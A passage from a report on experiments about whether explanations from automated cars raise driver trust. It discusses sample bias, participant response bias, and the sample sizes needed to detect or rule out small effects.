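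Many of the participants were also young, including those in Hock's, Ehrhardt's and Hamid's experiments. Six of the 25 studies in the Finnish review recruited from technical institutes, where people may already trust new technology. Age may matter for explanations. Ranjan and colleagues cite a study in which older drivers were more likely than younger ones to want the car to ask permission before acting. The meta-analysis of human-like interfaces found that these interfaces increased trust more the older the participants were.

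When one version of a car has a display and the other has none, participants can easily guess which one the researchers hope they will prefer, and this may bias their answers. In *"Yours is better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI*, Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) found in 450 interviews in Bangalore that people were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer a device if they believed the interviewer had developed it.

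Behaviour can change for the same reason. In *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments*, people performed better with a keyboard, and rated it more highly, when they believed it came from research. So if participants override the car less often when it has an interface, that could be partly because they are trying to help the researchers.

Giving each person only one message, as in the direct test outlined earlier, also reduces this problem. Someone who reads "keeping more distance" cannot know that another group also reads "queue ahead". The problem is harder to avoid in the comparison with a silent car, because people who see a new message on a screen may guess that the experiment is about it.

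### How many people a test needs

The group size suggested earlier for a direct test follows from a standard formula. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations at the 5% significance level, a researcher needs

separate groups: *n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3² ≈ 175 people in each group

same people in both conditions: *n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3² ≈ 87 people in all

In the formulas, 1.96 is the cut-off for significance and 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance of detecting an effect. When the same people give both ratings, 0.3 is the average change divided by the spread of individual changes. This is equivalent to the 0.3 for separate groups only if each person's two ratings correlate at 0.5. Detecting the same average change takes about 52 people if the correlation is 0.7 and about 122 if it is 0.3.

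Simulator studies typically have 30 to 60 participants. The table shows the chance that studies of this size would detect a true effect of 0.3, and the smallest observed difference, in standard deviations, that would be statistically significant.

| Participants in total | Same people: chance | Same people: smallest significant difference | Two groups: chance | Two groups: smallest significant difference |
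|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 36% | 0.37 | 12% | 0.75 |
| 40 | 46% | 0.32 | 15% | 0.64 |
| 60 | 63% | 0.26 | 21% | 0.52 |

A null result from a study with groups of 20 can rule out only a fairly large effect. If both groups gave the same average rating, the data would still be compatible with an explanation that raised or lowered trust by up to 0.64 standard deviations. If the true effect is 0.3 standard deviations, the observed difference must be more than twice that to reach significance, so any significant result will exaggerate the effect.

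Small samples could also explain much of the disagreement among the studies that Ranjan's team reviewed. The review includes some form of significance analysis for thirteen of the fourteen trust studies, and seven of these found a significant increase. With the same sample sizes, a true increase of 0.3 standard deviations in every study would have produced about seven significant results if all thirteen had tested the same people in both conditions, and about three if all had compared two separate groups. Explanations may work in some settings and fail in others, but these mixed results don't prove it.

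Showing that giving a reason makes no useful difference requires slightly more people than detecting an effect. If the true effect is zero, a researcher needs about 190 people per group for an 80% chance of showing that it lies between −0.3 and 0.3. The direct test has four groups and would therefore need about 760 people. Few simulator laboratories could recruit that many, so several would have to run the same experiment and pool their data.
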